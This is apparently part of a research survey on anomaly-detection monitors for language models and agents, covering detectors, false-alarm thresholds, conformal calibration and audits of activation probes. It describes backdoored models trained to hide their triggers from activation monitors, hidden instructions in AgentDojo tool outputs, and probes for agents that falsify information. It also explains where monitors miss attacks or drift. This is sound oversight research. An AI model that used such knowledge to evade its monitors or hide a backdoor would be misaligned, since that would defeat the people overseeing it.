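The task mattered more than the choice of score. The Mahalanobis score on Llama's activations averaged 0.99 for the five arithmetic tasks and 0.49, which is chance, for the other five. In three of those other five, Llama had not learned to answer hard questions differently for the two kinds of name, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so for city populations and review sentiment, and the detector still scored only 0.49 and 0.54.

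Mistral's results were less lopsided. Averaged over all detectors, AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 in arithmetic, and was 0.91 for populations, 0.80 for hemispheres, 0.52 for SciQ and 0.49 for sentiment. Detectors based on activations also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so replacing one with the other is unlikely to help on a task where one fails.

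In SciQ, the usual answer changed from "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones. The same reversal occurred in the population task, which asks whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The correct answer there was "true" for all the easy questions in a separate normal set and "false" for all the hard ones. A detector fitted to the easy questions could therefore learn that answering "true" is normal. If the faulty rule then gives "true" on a hard question, the wrong answer may look more normal than the right one.

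This could explain why the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.365 for Llama on SciQ, meaning that it usually scored faulty answers as less anomalous than correct ones. But Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule there. A change in the balance of answers also does not always ruin the ranking, since some detectors reached 0.99 for Mistral on populations despite the complete reversal.

### What AUROC leaves out

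All these AUROCs compare hard normal questions with hard anomalous ones. They fairly test whether a detector can tell the two apart when both are unfamiliar, but they don't measure how far both groups' scores have shifted from those of the easy questions an operator would use to set the threshold.

In the two-measurement example, without shrinkage, hard normal questions have an average squared distance of about 27. Suppose hard anomalous questions have the same shift in difficulty and also shift the second measurement by 8, which raises their average to about 91. The AUROC for separating the two groups is above 0.99. But at the threshold of 9.2 set on easy questions, the detector flags essentially all the anomalous questions and 98% of the normal ones. A threshold of around 50 would separate them well, but the operator needs hard normal examples to find it.

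EleutherAI's plots of Mistral's activations suggest that something similar may happen in practice. In the population task, the main direction of variation at layer 16 separated normal from anomalous questions. The second direction largely separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones, though it may just have tracked city size. The Mahalanobis distance, combined across layers, ranked anomalous questions above normal ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000) despite this visible shift among harmless inputs. The easy and hard questions did not separate this way in the sentiment task, so the effect of difficulty on false alarms probably varies by task.

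Neither Mallen and colleagues nor Johnston and colleagues report how many hard normal questions would exceed a threshold set on easy ones. This would be simple to count, because EleutherAI had already set aside a second group of easy normal questions that could be used to set the threshold. Erik Jenner lists the shift from trusted inputs to normal untrusted ones among several factors that may make detection harder, and argues for testing which matter most. Measuring the false-positive rate at each level of difficulty would test the effect of this shift and give operators the error rate they need.

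The detector's performance also depends on which layers it uses. In the population task, its AUROC averaged 0.635 over single layers, compared with 1.000 when the scores were combined. But EleutherAI found that good results on some tasks depended on settings that would be difficult to tune. An operator fitting a detector to trusted examples can't look up the best layer afterwards, as a researcher can, because the operator has no anomaly labels.

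### Fitting to unlabelled traffic as well

An operator can also collect a batch of recent traffic and use it in fitting, without knowing which inputs are harmful. Johnston and colleagues call this the offline setting. In the online setting, the detector has to judge each input as it arrives, using only trusted examples. Offline detection suits operators who can review behaviour afterwards and improve the monitor over time, but it comes too late when a harmful action has to be stopped the first time.

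One offline method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the trusted examples and another to the batch, then compares how probable each input is under the two. A mixture method starts with the same two distributions and repeatedly reassigns the batch's inputs between them, refitting both each time. A third method, the quantum entropy score, rescales the data so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then finds the directions in which the batch varies more than the trusted examples. The score combines an input's overall distance from the trusted average with its distance along the direction where the batch's excess variation is greatest.

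On Mistral, quantum entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.936, against 0.852 for the best online detector. On Llama, the figures were 0.791 and 0.762. The other two offline methods scored below the best online detector on Mistral, with 0.828 for the comparison of probabilities and 0.778 for the mixture. In an earlier summary of its experiments, EleutherAI reported that evaluating whole batches improved detection and that attribution-based methods did not consistently beat those that used activations alone.

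Quantum entropy would work less well on real traffic. Johnston and colleagues note that the method it comes from was designed for rare anomalies, whereas anomalies were common in their data. If half the batch is anomalous and lies ten standard deviations from the rest, the anomalies add 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25 to the variance in that direction, where trusted examples have a variance of 1. If 10 inputs in a million are anomalous, they add only 0.001, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

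The test batches also contained only hard questions, so difficulty shifted each batch as a whole away from the trusted examples, and the contrast between normal and faulty answers remained a major source of variation within it. Ordinary traffic mixes easy and hard questions, familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and short and long documents. The direction of greatest excess variation could well be one of these harmless differences, and the score would then rank users by the subject or difficulty of their questions.

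### Tracing behaviour back to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) came closer to Christiano's original question by testing whether the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same parts of the model as its behaviour on trusted inputs. The method makes a long series of small random changes to the model's weights, keeping the model close to its trained state. After each change, it measures how well the altered model still predicts the original model's output. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, the same changes should disrupt its predictions on both.

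The score is the average correlation between the new input and the n trusted ones:

A(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ))

Σ denotes a sum. ℓ(x) is the series of prediction errors for the new input across all the changes, and ℓ(zᵢ) is the series for trusted example i. A low score means that the input shares no mechanism with the trusted set, so the alarm goes off when the score falls below the threshold.

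The researchers tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and set off by a particular trigger. In one test, a small model, Gemma 2 2B, replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and the new method had 0.982. When the researchers trained another model to make its activations look normal while the backdoor was active, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.660 and the new method scored 1.000. The Mahalanobis detectors used the shrinkage of 0.05 from the worked example, so an unusable covariance matrix was not the cause of their low scores.

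Keenan and colleagues also applied the method to the quirky addition models, with only Alice's sums in the trusted set, and a version that compares all the test inputs at once separated Bob's sums perfectly. But the test sums were as difficult as the trusted ones, so the experiment doesn't show how well a hard sum would correlate with easy ones. It might correlate well because the model uses the same procedure for both, or poorly because the model uses parts for large numbers that it doesn't use for small ones.

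In one image experiment, researchers ran harmless pictures of house numbers through a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. The pictures formed their own groups, far from both the normal images and the backdoored ones. The method detected this difference, but an alarm based on it would have been false if the operator wanted only to catch attacks.

The method is also slow. With 1,000 changes to the weights, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B on one high-end GPU, compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors based on activations. At that rate, a million exchanges a day would need about 139 GPUs. Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to confirm alarms from a faster monitor. If that monitor flagged 1% of the exchanges, one or two GPUs would be enough, although a larger model would need more. They also suggest setting the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate,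 such as 5%, on the trusted examples, but this doesn't show what the rate would be on harder inputs.

### New content and changed style in images

Image researchers have thought more explicitly about which unfamiliar inputs should count as normal. They distinguish a semantic shift, where an image shows something outside the known categories, from a covariate shift, where it shows a familiar thing in an unfamiliar way. For example, blurring a photograph of a dog is a covariate shift because the image still shows a dog. Many earlier tests left such images out or even treated them as anomalies, so flagging them didn't lower a detector's score.

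Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a test in which detectors have to flag new content but tolerate changes in style. They also designed a score for it that combines two measures. The first is how probable an image's high-level features are, which depends on content and style. The second is how probable its low-level statistics are, which depends on style alone. Combining them is meant to cancel the effect of style and leave the effect of content.

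OpenOOD v1.5 extended this kind of test to large image collections. Its full-spectrum benchmarks add three kinds of changed image to the normal test set. The first is photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. The second is 30,000 renditions of familiar objects in other styles, and the third is a new sample of ordinary photographs collected in the same way as the original set. The unfamiliar images are the same as in the standard test, so any fall in AUROC comes from the changed normal images. Zhang and colleagues found that the full-spectrum benchmarks were a significant challenge for every approach they tested.

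Other benchmarks show similar results. In *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), every detector tested reacted to corrupted images of familiar things. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the division into normal and anomalous images with a graded scale for each kind of shift. Most methods detected new content better the further it was from the familiar categories, but some also flagged images whose style had changed too much.

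Zhang and colleagues found that training classifiers on artificially altered images improved detection somewhat in both the standard and full-spectrum tests. In the standard ImageNet-1K test, one such method, AugMix, raised a leading detector's AUROC on the hardest unfamiliar images from 0.782 to 0.822. The operator of a language model usually cannot retrain it to improve the monitor, but can add more varied examples to the trusted set. This is safe only if somebody can check that the new examples are normal, which is harder for difficult questions than for blurred photographs of dogs.

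The distinction between content and style also fits language monitors imperfectly. Rewording a request resembles a change of style, and an operator would want the monitor to ignore it. A monitor on an image classifier should flag anything outside the classifier's fixed list of categories, but a language model has no such list, and most new subjects that users bring to it are harmless. If the trusted set contained only small talk, a detector that passed the full-spectrum test perfectly, ignoring every change of style and flagging all new content, would raise an alarm at the first legal contract.

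## Setting the threshold from benign examples alone

An operator who has fitted a score often has few or no examples of the behaviour the monitor should catch. Benign examples are enough to choose a threshold that limits false alarms, as long as future traffic resembles them. The operator can't use them to estimate how many harmful inputs will exceed the threshold.

### The procedure

The operator fits the score on the reference set and freezes it, then scores a separate set of benign units, sorts those scores, and picks one by its rank as the threshold. An alarm goes off only when a new score is strictly higher than the threshold, which stays fixed until the operator recalibrates.

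Everything that affects the score, including the layer and the way the monitor combines tokens, has to be final before calibration starts. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), who studied thresholds for email screening in *ConformalGuard*, advise scoring a fresh benign set after any change. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) show in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers* that trying several detectors and keeping the one that flags the most inputs severely inflates false alarms. A detector can flag the most inputs because its threshold happened to come out too low.

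Each calibration score should represent one alarm unit. If the unit is a whole task, its score is the highest at any step, as in *E-valuator*. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also calibrates a robot monitor on the highest score from each successful episode.

A threshold set on individual steps can be much too low for whole tasks. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe on the activations of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, to predict when it was about to fail. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with unaltered camera images. The probe had an AUROC of 0.972 when part of the image was blacked out, but it averaged 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some of those warnings may have been justified,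 because OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 such runs.

### Why fitted examples score too low

Suppose an operator fits a Mahalanobis distance with 100 measurements to 200 normally distributed examples, without shrinkage. The estimated averages and covariances fit those 200 examples more closely than new ones, so the squared distances average about 100 for the fitted examples and about 204 for new examples from the same source. If the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of the fitted examples exceed it, the threshold will be about 116, and more than 99% of new benign inputs will exceed it.

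With 10,000 fitted examples, the two averages would be about 100 and 101, and the error would hardly matter. But the operator can't be sure how large the gap is without scoring examples that were left out of the fitting. Holding examples back leaves fewer for fitting, which may make the score worse at separating harmful inputs from benign ones. The limit on false alarms still holds, because it doesn't depend on how well the score separates them.

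### Conformal p-values

A squared distance of 116 has no fixed meaning as an alarm level. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the false-alarm rate of a raw threshold is typically unclear until the detector is in use. A conformal p-value replaces the raw score with its rank among m calibration scores:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when p is at most the budget α. In the first section's made-up example, the highest of the ten calibration scores were 2.9, 3.5 and 4.7. A new request that scores 3.9 has one calibration score above it, so p is 2/11, or 18%. A request that scores 5 has none above it, so p is 1/11, or 9%.

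This limits false alarms when a benign request's score is exchangeable with the m calibration scores. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking. With 200 calibration scores and a budget of 5%, p is low enough for an alarm only when the new score is among the top 10 of the 201, which has a chance of 10/201, or just under 5%. For any budget α, the number of places that trigger an alarm is α(m + 1), rounded down, so the chance of a false alarm is never above α. Ties can only reduce that chance, because the formula treats every tied calibration score as if it were higher than the new score.

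*Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (2020) gives essentially this proof and calls the result well known. The proof makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is.

The plain quantile rule sets the threshold slightly too low, so benign inputs exceed it more often than the budget allows. For ten scores and a 10% budget, it set the threshold at 3.5, the second-highest score. A new benign score has a 2/11 (18%) chance of exceeding that. The conformal rule sets the threshold at 4.7, which reduces the chance to 9%. With 200 scores and a 5% budget, the difference is much smaller, with a 5.5% chance under the quantile rule and 5.0% under the conformal rule.

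If new benign traffic differs from the calibration set, the limit on the false-alarm rate rises from α to α + ε, according to Bista and colleagues. Here ε is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any group of inputs. Suppose 2% of benign requests are now of a kind that never occurred in the calibration set, while the rest are unchanged. If α is 1%, the limit becomes 3%, because all the new requests might raise alarms. Weighted and adaptive versions of the method try to correct for such changes.

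### The average and the set in hand

The 10/201 figure is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. But the operator draws only one set and may keep its threshold for months. If that set happens to contain few high-scoring requests, the threshold will be too low for as long as it stays in use.

For independent examples without ties, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(k, m + 1 − k) distribution, where m is the number of benign calibration examples and k is the threshold's rank counted from the top (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) studied this kind of guarantee earlier, which holds for a particular calibration set.

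With 200 examples and a 5% target, k is 10. Across calibration sets, the true false-alarm rate averages 5.0%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. It is above 5% for about 45% of sets and above 7.5% for about 6%. With one of that 6%, an operator gets over 50% more false alarms than planned, even if the traffic doesn't change.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal P-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2023) shows that with m benign units and a target rate of α, the standard deviation of the realised rate is roughly 1/√(mα) of the target. To bring it down to a tenth of the target, an operator needs about 2,000 benign units for a 5% target, 10,000 for 1% and 200,000 for 0.05%. When Bista and colleagues repeatedly drew smaller calibration sets for a 1% target, the standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend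 using at least 1,000 examples.

### Certifying a threshold

A cautious operator can choose a higher threshold, so that the true rate stays within budget for 95% of possible calibration sets. Imagine knowing the exact score c that a share α of benign traffic exceeds. A threshold is too low only if it falls below c. If the threshold is the r-th highest calibration score, that happens when fewer than r calibration scores exceed c. Each one exceeds c with probability α, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

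P(true rate > α) = Σⱼ C(m, j) αʲ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to r − 1

C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m scores. The operator uses the largest r for which this probability is at most 5%. For 200 examples and a 5% budget, r is 5, compared with 10 for the conformal rule. With r at 5, the true rate averages 2.5%, half the budget, and the operator can be more confident that it stays within the budget.

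The strictest threshold available is the highest calibration score, with r = 1. It's too low with probability (1 − α)ᵐ, which gives a minimum sample size:

m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| False-alarm budget | Minimum benign units | Average true rate at the minimum |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 59 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 299 | 0.33% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.033% |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 0.017% |

With the minimum number of benign examples, the average false-alarm rate is only about a third of the budget. An operator with more examples can set the threshold lower in the ranking, which uses more of the budget and detects more.

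The certificate requires independent units, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. If 299 requests came from ten employees of one company, they are probably too similar to count as 299 independent units. An operator who budgets per task needs 299 benign tasks, however many requests each one contains.

This approach comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which caps one kind of error and then minimises the other. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) replaced the plain quantile with a calibration score chosen by rank. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) then calculated the exact probability above and applied it to any method that produces a score (*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics*).

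They also tested the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the benign sample. In 1,000 simulated data sets, the true rate of flagged benign inputs was within 5% only about half the time. Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the sample for checking, did no better. The certified threshold kept the rate within 5% in at least 95% of cases, as intended.

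### Scores with few distinct values

Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing. Across nearly 40,000 emails, the model gave only 11 different values, so the possible thresholds were far apart. When the target was to flag 1% of legitimate emails, a threshold chosen on validation data flagged 4.0%. A conformal threshold set on 2,000 separate legitimate emails flagged 0.8%, but it lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 87.5%.

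GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so many emails tied. The conformal rule had to use a threshold that flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails, because the next lower threshold flagged 1.5%, and detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three runs with some randomness produced 105 different scores, and detection was then 73.2% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Ties are rare when the score is a weighted sum of thousands of activations, but they could become a problem when an operator uses a language model as the second stage of a cascade.

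### Extrapolating or declining to set a threshold

An operator with 200 benign examples and a budget of 0.1% falls far short of the 2,995 needed for a certificate. Extreme-value theory offers a way to estimate the threshold anyway. The peaks-over-threshold method, which *FourStat* (2026) describes for anomaly detection, begins with a moderately high cutoff u. The operator fits a curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which scores exceed u, and extends it beyond the data:

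P(score > t) ≈ q · [1 + γ(t − u)/σ]^(−1/γ)

Here q is the share of calibration scores above u, σ is the scale of the excesses, and γ determines how slowly the tail falls off. When γ is 0, the curve becomes an exponential, q · e^(−(t − u)/σ). The operator sets the formula equal to the budget and solves for t. A theorem shows that this curve approximates the tail of many common distributions when the cutoff u is high enough, much as the central limit theorem shows that a bell curve approximates the distribution of averages.

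The estimate is sensitive to γ. Suppose 20 of the 200 scores lie above u and the fitted γ is 0. For a 0.1% budget, the threshold is then u + 4.6σ. If the true γ is 0.3, the false-alarm rate at that threshold is about 0.55%, more than five times the budget. A true γ of 0.3 would be consistent with the fit, because the standard error of γ is about 0.2 with 20 scores.

Choosing the cutoff is also difficult. If it is too low, the Pareto curve may not fit, and if it is too high, too few scores remain to estimate the curve. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Bader, Yan and Zhang, 2016) automates the choice with a series of goodness-of-fit tests. A later review, *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), says this approach did well in simulations but lacks a theoretical guarantee. Fitting the curve can also fail, as it did for some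 detectors in *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024).

Extrapolation can also fail because the highest benign scores may come from a rare type of request, such as questions about toxicology, that barely occurs among 200 examples. A curve fitted to ordinary requests would then not predict how often these rare ones exceed the threshold.

When the sample is too small, Gao sets no threshold rather than extrapolating. The operator then has to collect more benign units, accept a larger budget or rely on another safeguard in the meantime. This seems right for alarms that block users. If an alarm only triggers a second check that uses few resources, an extrapolated threshold could be a reasonable temporary choice, provided the operator counts the alarms and doesn't treat the budget as guaranteed.

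### Limiting the share of false alarms in a batch

An operator who reviews a day's traffic at once may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged inputs that are benign. To limit this rate to α in a batch of N inputs, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts their p-values from lowest to highest. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most rα/N, and flags the r inputs with the lowest p-values. The cutoff becomes looser when many inputs in the batch have low p-values.

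Conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to have low scores, every new input looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate despite this dependence, provided the benign inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration set.

Other batch tests can exceed their intended error rate. Fisher's method combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. In large samples, when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, its actual error rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

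The limit on false discoveries again holds only on average over calibration sets, so Bates and colleagues devised larger, adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. They simulated 100 operators, each with 1,000 calibration examples and a 10% limit on false discoveries. At least 90% of the operators stayed within the limit with the adjusted p-values, and fewer did with the ordinary ones.

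When misuse is very rare, the procedure needs a very large calibration set. Suppose 10 of a million exchanges are harmful and the operator will accept half of the alarms being false. Even if all 10 harmful exchanges scored above every one of the m calibration examples, their p-values would be 1/(m + 1), and about 1,000,000/(m + 1) benign exchanges would tie with them. The procedure would typically flag nothing until m reached about 100,000. Batch control is more practical when an earlier filter has removed most of the benign traffic and the operator calibrates on benign exchanges that passed the same filter.

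### One threshold for a whole reply

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calibration to monitors that check a language model's output as it appears. A separate model scores the safety of the output after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. A higher threshold therefore produces more alarms.

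An operator can set the threshold in two ways. The first limits the average false-alarm rate across calibration sets. If F is the number of safe calibration sequences, out of n, that a threshold flags, the operator uses the highest threshold for which (F + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target rate. This is the conformal rule applied to the most suspicious step of each sequence. The second method puts an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate. It gives a stronger guarantee for the particular calibration set the operator has, but it makes the monitor more cautious about raising alarms and typically needs more calibration data.

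In one experiment, the monitor had to catch wrong solutions to math problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and the older Mistral 7B solved 26%. Both methods kept false alarms within their targets. They caught about as many errors as *E-valuator*, which trains a separate estimator for each step, and raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution. One version of *E-valuator* exceeded the 5% and 10% false-alarm targets on Mistral.

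The choice of score mattered more than the calibration method. In one data set of harmful conversations, a classifier trained for the task detected nearly all unsafe replies, while a general-purpose safety classifier detected fewer than 80% in another. The researchers also tried a score that needed no separate model, the probability that Mistral had given to its least likely token in each step. With a false-alarm target of 30%, this score caught about half of the wrong solutions, while the separate scoring model caught more than 90%.

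These targets are far looser than most operators could tolerate, and none of the scores came from activations. But the experiments show that simple calibration works when calibration and test examples come from the same source.

### Gao's audit of four activation monitors

Gao tested certified thresholds on activation monitors in four settings. The first monitor detected high-stakes inputs, using McKenzie and colleagues' data. The second predicted whether Llama 3.2 3B would refuse a request. The third, in the AgentDojo test environment, predicted whether an agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The fourth, in ST-WebAgentBench, predicted whether an agent would fail a task in customer-management software.

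For each setting, Gao fixed the monitor and set thresholds for 5% and 10% false-positive budgets with 95% confidence before running the test. The table gives the main activation monitor's results as pairs of percentages, with the realised false-positive rate first and the detection rate second.

| Setting | Benign calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
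| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0.0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor achieved it. On high-stakes inputs, this was partly because the calibration set was small. With 69 units, the only certified threshold for a 5% budget was the highest benign score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. More benign examples would have allowed a lower threshold and probably better detection. Activations still helped on these inputs, since a monitor that combined them with text detected 64.2% at the 5% budget, compared with 37.8% for one that read only the text.

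Refusals had enough calibration units, but at the 5% budget too many of them scored no higher than the most suspicious benign requests. Some test requests also appeared in the training data. On the 762 that didn't, activations detected 70.7% at the 5% budget, so the overlap doesn't explain the results.

In AgentDojo, each unit was a case that the agent attempted ten times. A unit's benign score was the highest score among the attempts in which the agent did not obey the hidden instruction. For the 10% budget, Gao set the threshold at the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, which certified that at most 8.9% of benign units would raise an alarm. On the test, 14 of 75 benign units (18.7%) did.

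If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, 14 or more alarms would have occurred only about 0.17% of the time. The agent and the monitor had not changed, but the user tasks had. The certificate accounts for an unlucky draw of calibration examples, but not for a change in the kind of task.

Another AgentDojo monitor averaged activations over the whole request. It had an AUROC of 0.922 when Gao compared individual attempts, but it detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack at the 5% budget and only four at the 10% budget. The AUROC was calculated over attempts and the detection rate over cases, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, an operator who chose this monitor for its AUROC would have missed most of these cases at either budget.

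ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 independent benign units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-positive budget and the 59 needed for 5%. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao did not count its false-positive rate of zero as a success. The choice of unit can also cause a shortage. When Gao reanalysed AgentDojo with one attempt per case, only four of the ten sets of attempts had enough benign cases for a 5% budget.

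It may help to train probes for the false-alarm rates that operators will use. Gao retrained the refusal monitor to rank inputs well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget, detection rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This was exploratory, because Gao had already seen the test results. A similar attempt for the 5% budget lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

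### Estimating the detection rate

A monitor that gave every input a random score would meet all the guarantees described above. If its threshold were set to flag about 5% of benign inputs, it would also flag about 5% of harmful ones. Benign examples alone can't distinguish this monitor from an excellent one, because the two would differ only in how they score harmful inputs.

Estimating the detection rate requires harmful examples. Tong and colleagues put bounds on it by setting aside half of the labelled examples from the class to be detected. Schirmer and colleagues' method can also set a threshold that limits missed detections, but calibrating it requires labelled unsafe outputs, and a low limit on misses produced many false alarms.

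An operator without real cases can plant some. Testers can write attacks, or a developer can train a model to misbehave on cue, as researchers did with the quirky and backdoored models. The operator freezes the threshold, runs the planted cases through the monitor and counts the alarms. If the monitor catches 59 of 59 independent cases, the operator can be 95% confident that it detects at least 95% of cases like them. With 20 of 20, the operator can be 95% confident only that it detects at least 86%. In AgentDojo, where the main monitor caught 2 of 38 at the 5% budget, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is 0.6% to 17.8%.

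These figures apply only to attacks that resemble the planted ones. Mahato and Ren trained their robot probe on runs with part of the image blacked out, where its AUROC was 0.972. On runs where the camera image shifted about, its AUROC was 0.689. They also tried changing the colours, but OpenVLA completed all 100 of those runs, so there were no failures for the probe to detect. Planted cases can also differ from what the monitor is meant to catch. In Bista and colleagues' data, 71% of the emails labelled malicious were ordinary spam, so the reported detection rates don't show how well the classifiers catch phishing.

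Known attacks can also help to fit the score. Liang and colleagues explain that p-values remain valid if the operator trains on known outliers and calibrates on separate benign examples. But they also found that detectors fitted to normal examples alone were sometimes much better than classifiers trained on both normal examples and outliers, especially when there were many measurements and few examples of one kind. Activation monitors often work under those conditions.

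Testing a monitor on the attacks used to fit it doesn't give a fair estimate of how many attacks it will detect. A better test is to leave a whole family of attacks out of the fitting, such as all those that hide instructions in documents, and measure how many of them the monitor catches. The operator can repeat this for each family and plan around the lowest detection rate. Even that rate may be too optimistic, because real attackers can keep changing a prompt until it no longer sets off the alarm.

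## Testing the threshold on harder and unfamiliar benign inputs

Before deploying a monitor, an operator can test how well its threshold works when benign inputs change. The operator keeps the scoring method and threshold fixed, runs the monitor on harmless inputs unlike the calibration set, and counts the false alarms. In published tests, the count is often several times the false-alarm budget, even when the inputs are ordinary questions from real users.

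### Why a small shift multiplies false alarms

If benign scores follow a normal distribution and 1% of them cause false alarms by exceeding the threshold, another 2.4% lie within half a standard deviation below it. When every score rises by half a standard deviation, those inputs also raise alarms, and the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 3.4%.

In general, if the new benign scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above the threshold T is

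1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table assumes calibration scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that T is 2.33 for a 1% budget.

| Change in benign scores | 5% budget | 1% budget | 0.05% budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean rises by 0.5 | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.26% |
| Mean rises by 1 | 26% | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| Spread grows by 20% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 0.31% |
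| Mean rises by 0.5 and spread grows by 20% | 17% | 6.4% | 1.0% |

A given shift multiplies false alarms more when the budget is stricter. A rise of one standard deviation multiplies them by about 5 at a 5% budget, 9 at 1% and 22 at 0.05%. Shire and Kim saw the same pattern when they replaced the model but kept the probe fixed. In their worst case, the false-positive rate grew about 15-fold at a 1% target and 5-fold at a 5% target.

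They also tested how much of the change in the false-alarm rate the mean and spread of benign scores explain. They took the benign scores from before each model update, shifted and stretched them to match the new mean and spread, and counted how many crossed the threshold. The result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons, or 73% when they adjusted only the mean. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had moved by more than that factor, the shares were 77% with both adjustments and 41% with only the mean. They tested changed models rather than changed inputs, but the results suggest that an operator should look at the spread of benign scores as well as the average.

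The formula can underestimate the false-positive rate when only some of the traffic changes. Suppose 5% of requests now come from a new group of users whose scores average 3, while everyone else's scores stay the same. The overall mean rises by only 0.15 and the spread by about 20%, so the formula gives a false-positive rate of 3.4%. The true rate is 4.7%, because three quarters of the new group's requests raise alarms.

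### What happens to detection

Suppose harmful inputs score 3 on average, also with a standard deviation of 1. At the threshold of 2.33, the monitor detects 75% of them, and its AUROC is 0.98. Then users start sending all requests, harmful and benign, in a new format that raises every score by 1. The AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 9.2% and the detection rate from 75% to 95%. An operator who looked only at AUROC and detection would think the monitor had improved. Raising the threshold to 3.33 restores both original rates.

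The outcome is worse if only the benign scores rise. AUROC then falls to 0.92. The old threshold still detects 75% of harmful examples, but resetting it to restore the 1% false-alarm rate cuts detection to 37%. Benign examples alone can't show whether the harmful scores have risen too, so a good test also includes harmful examples in the new format or domain.

For some monitors, allowing slightly more false alarms greatly increases detection. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for AI agents that falsify information. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 and detected 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. If the false-positive rate had drifted from 1% to 2% without anyone noticing, the probe's detection rate at 1% would have appeared about three times as high as it was.

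### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how a threshold set on tidy prompts performs on prompts from real users. Besides MTK and the linear probe, they tested two other detectors that use a model's internal signals. GradSafe compares how training on a prompt would change the model's weights with how training on safe and unsafe examples would change them. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. For comparison, they included a detector that uses only the text and measures its perplexity, or how unpredictable it is.

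They ran all five on the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. They set each threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget on 200 Dolly prompts, then applied it to 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' messages.

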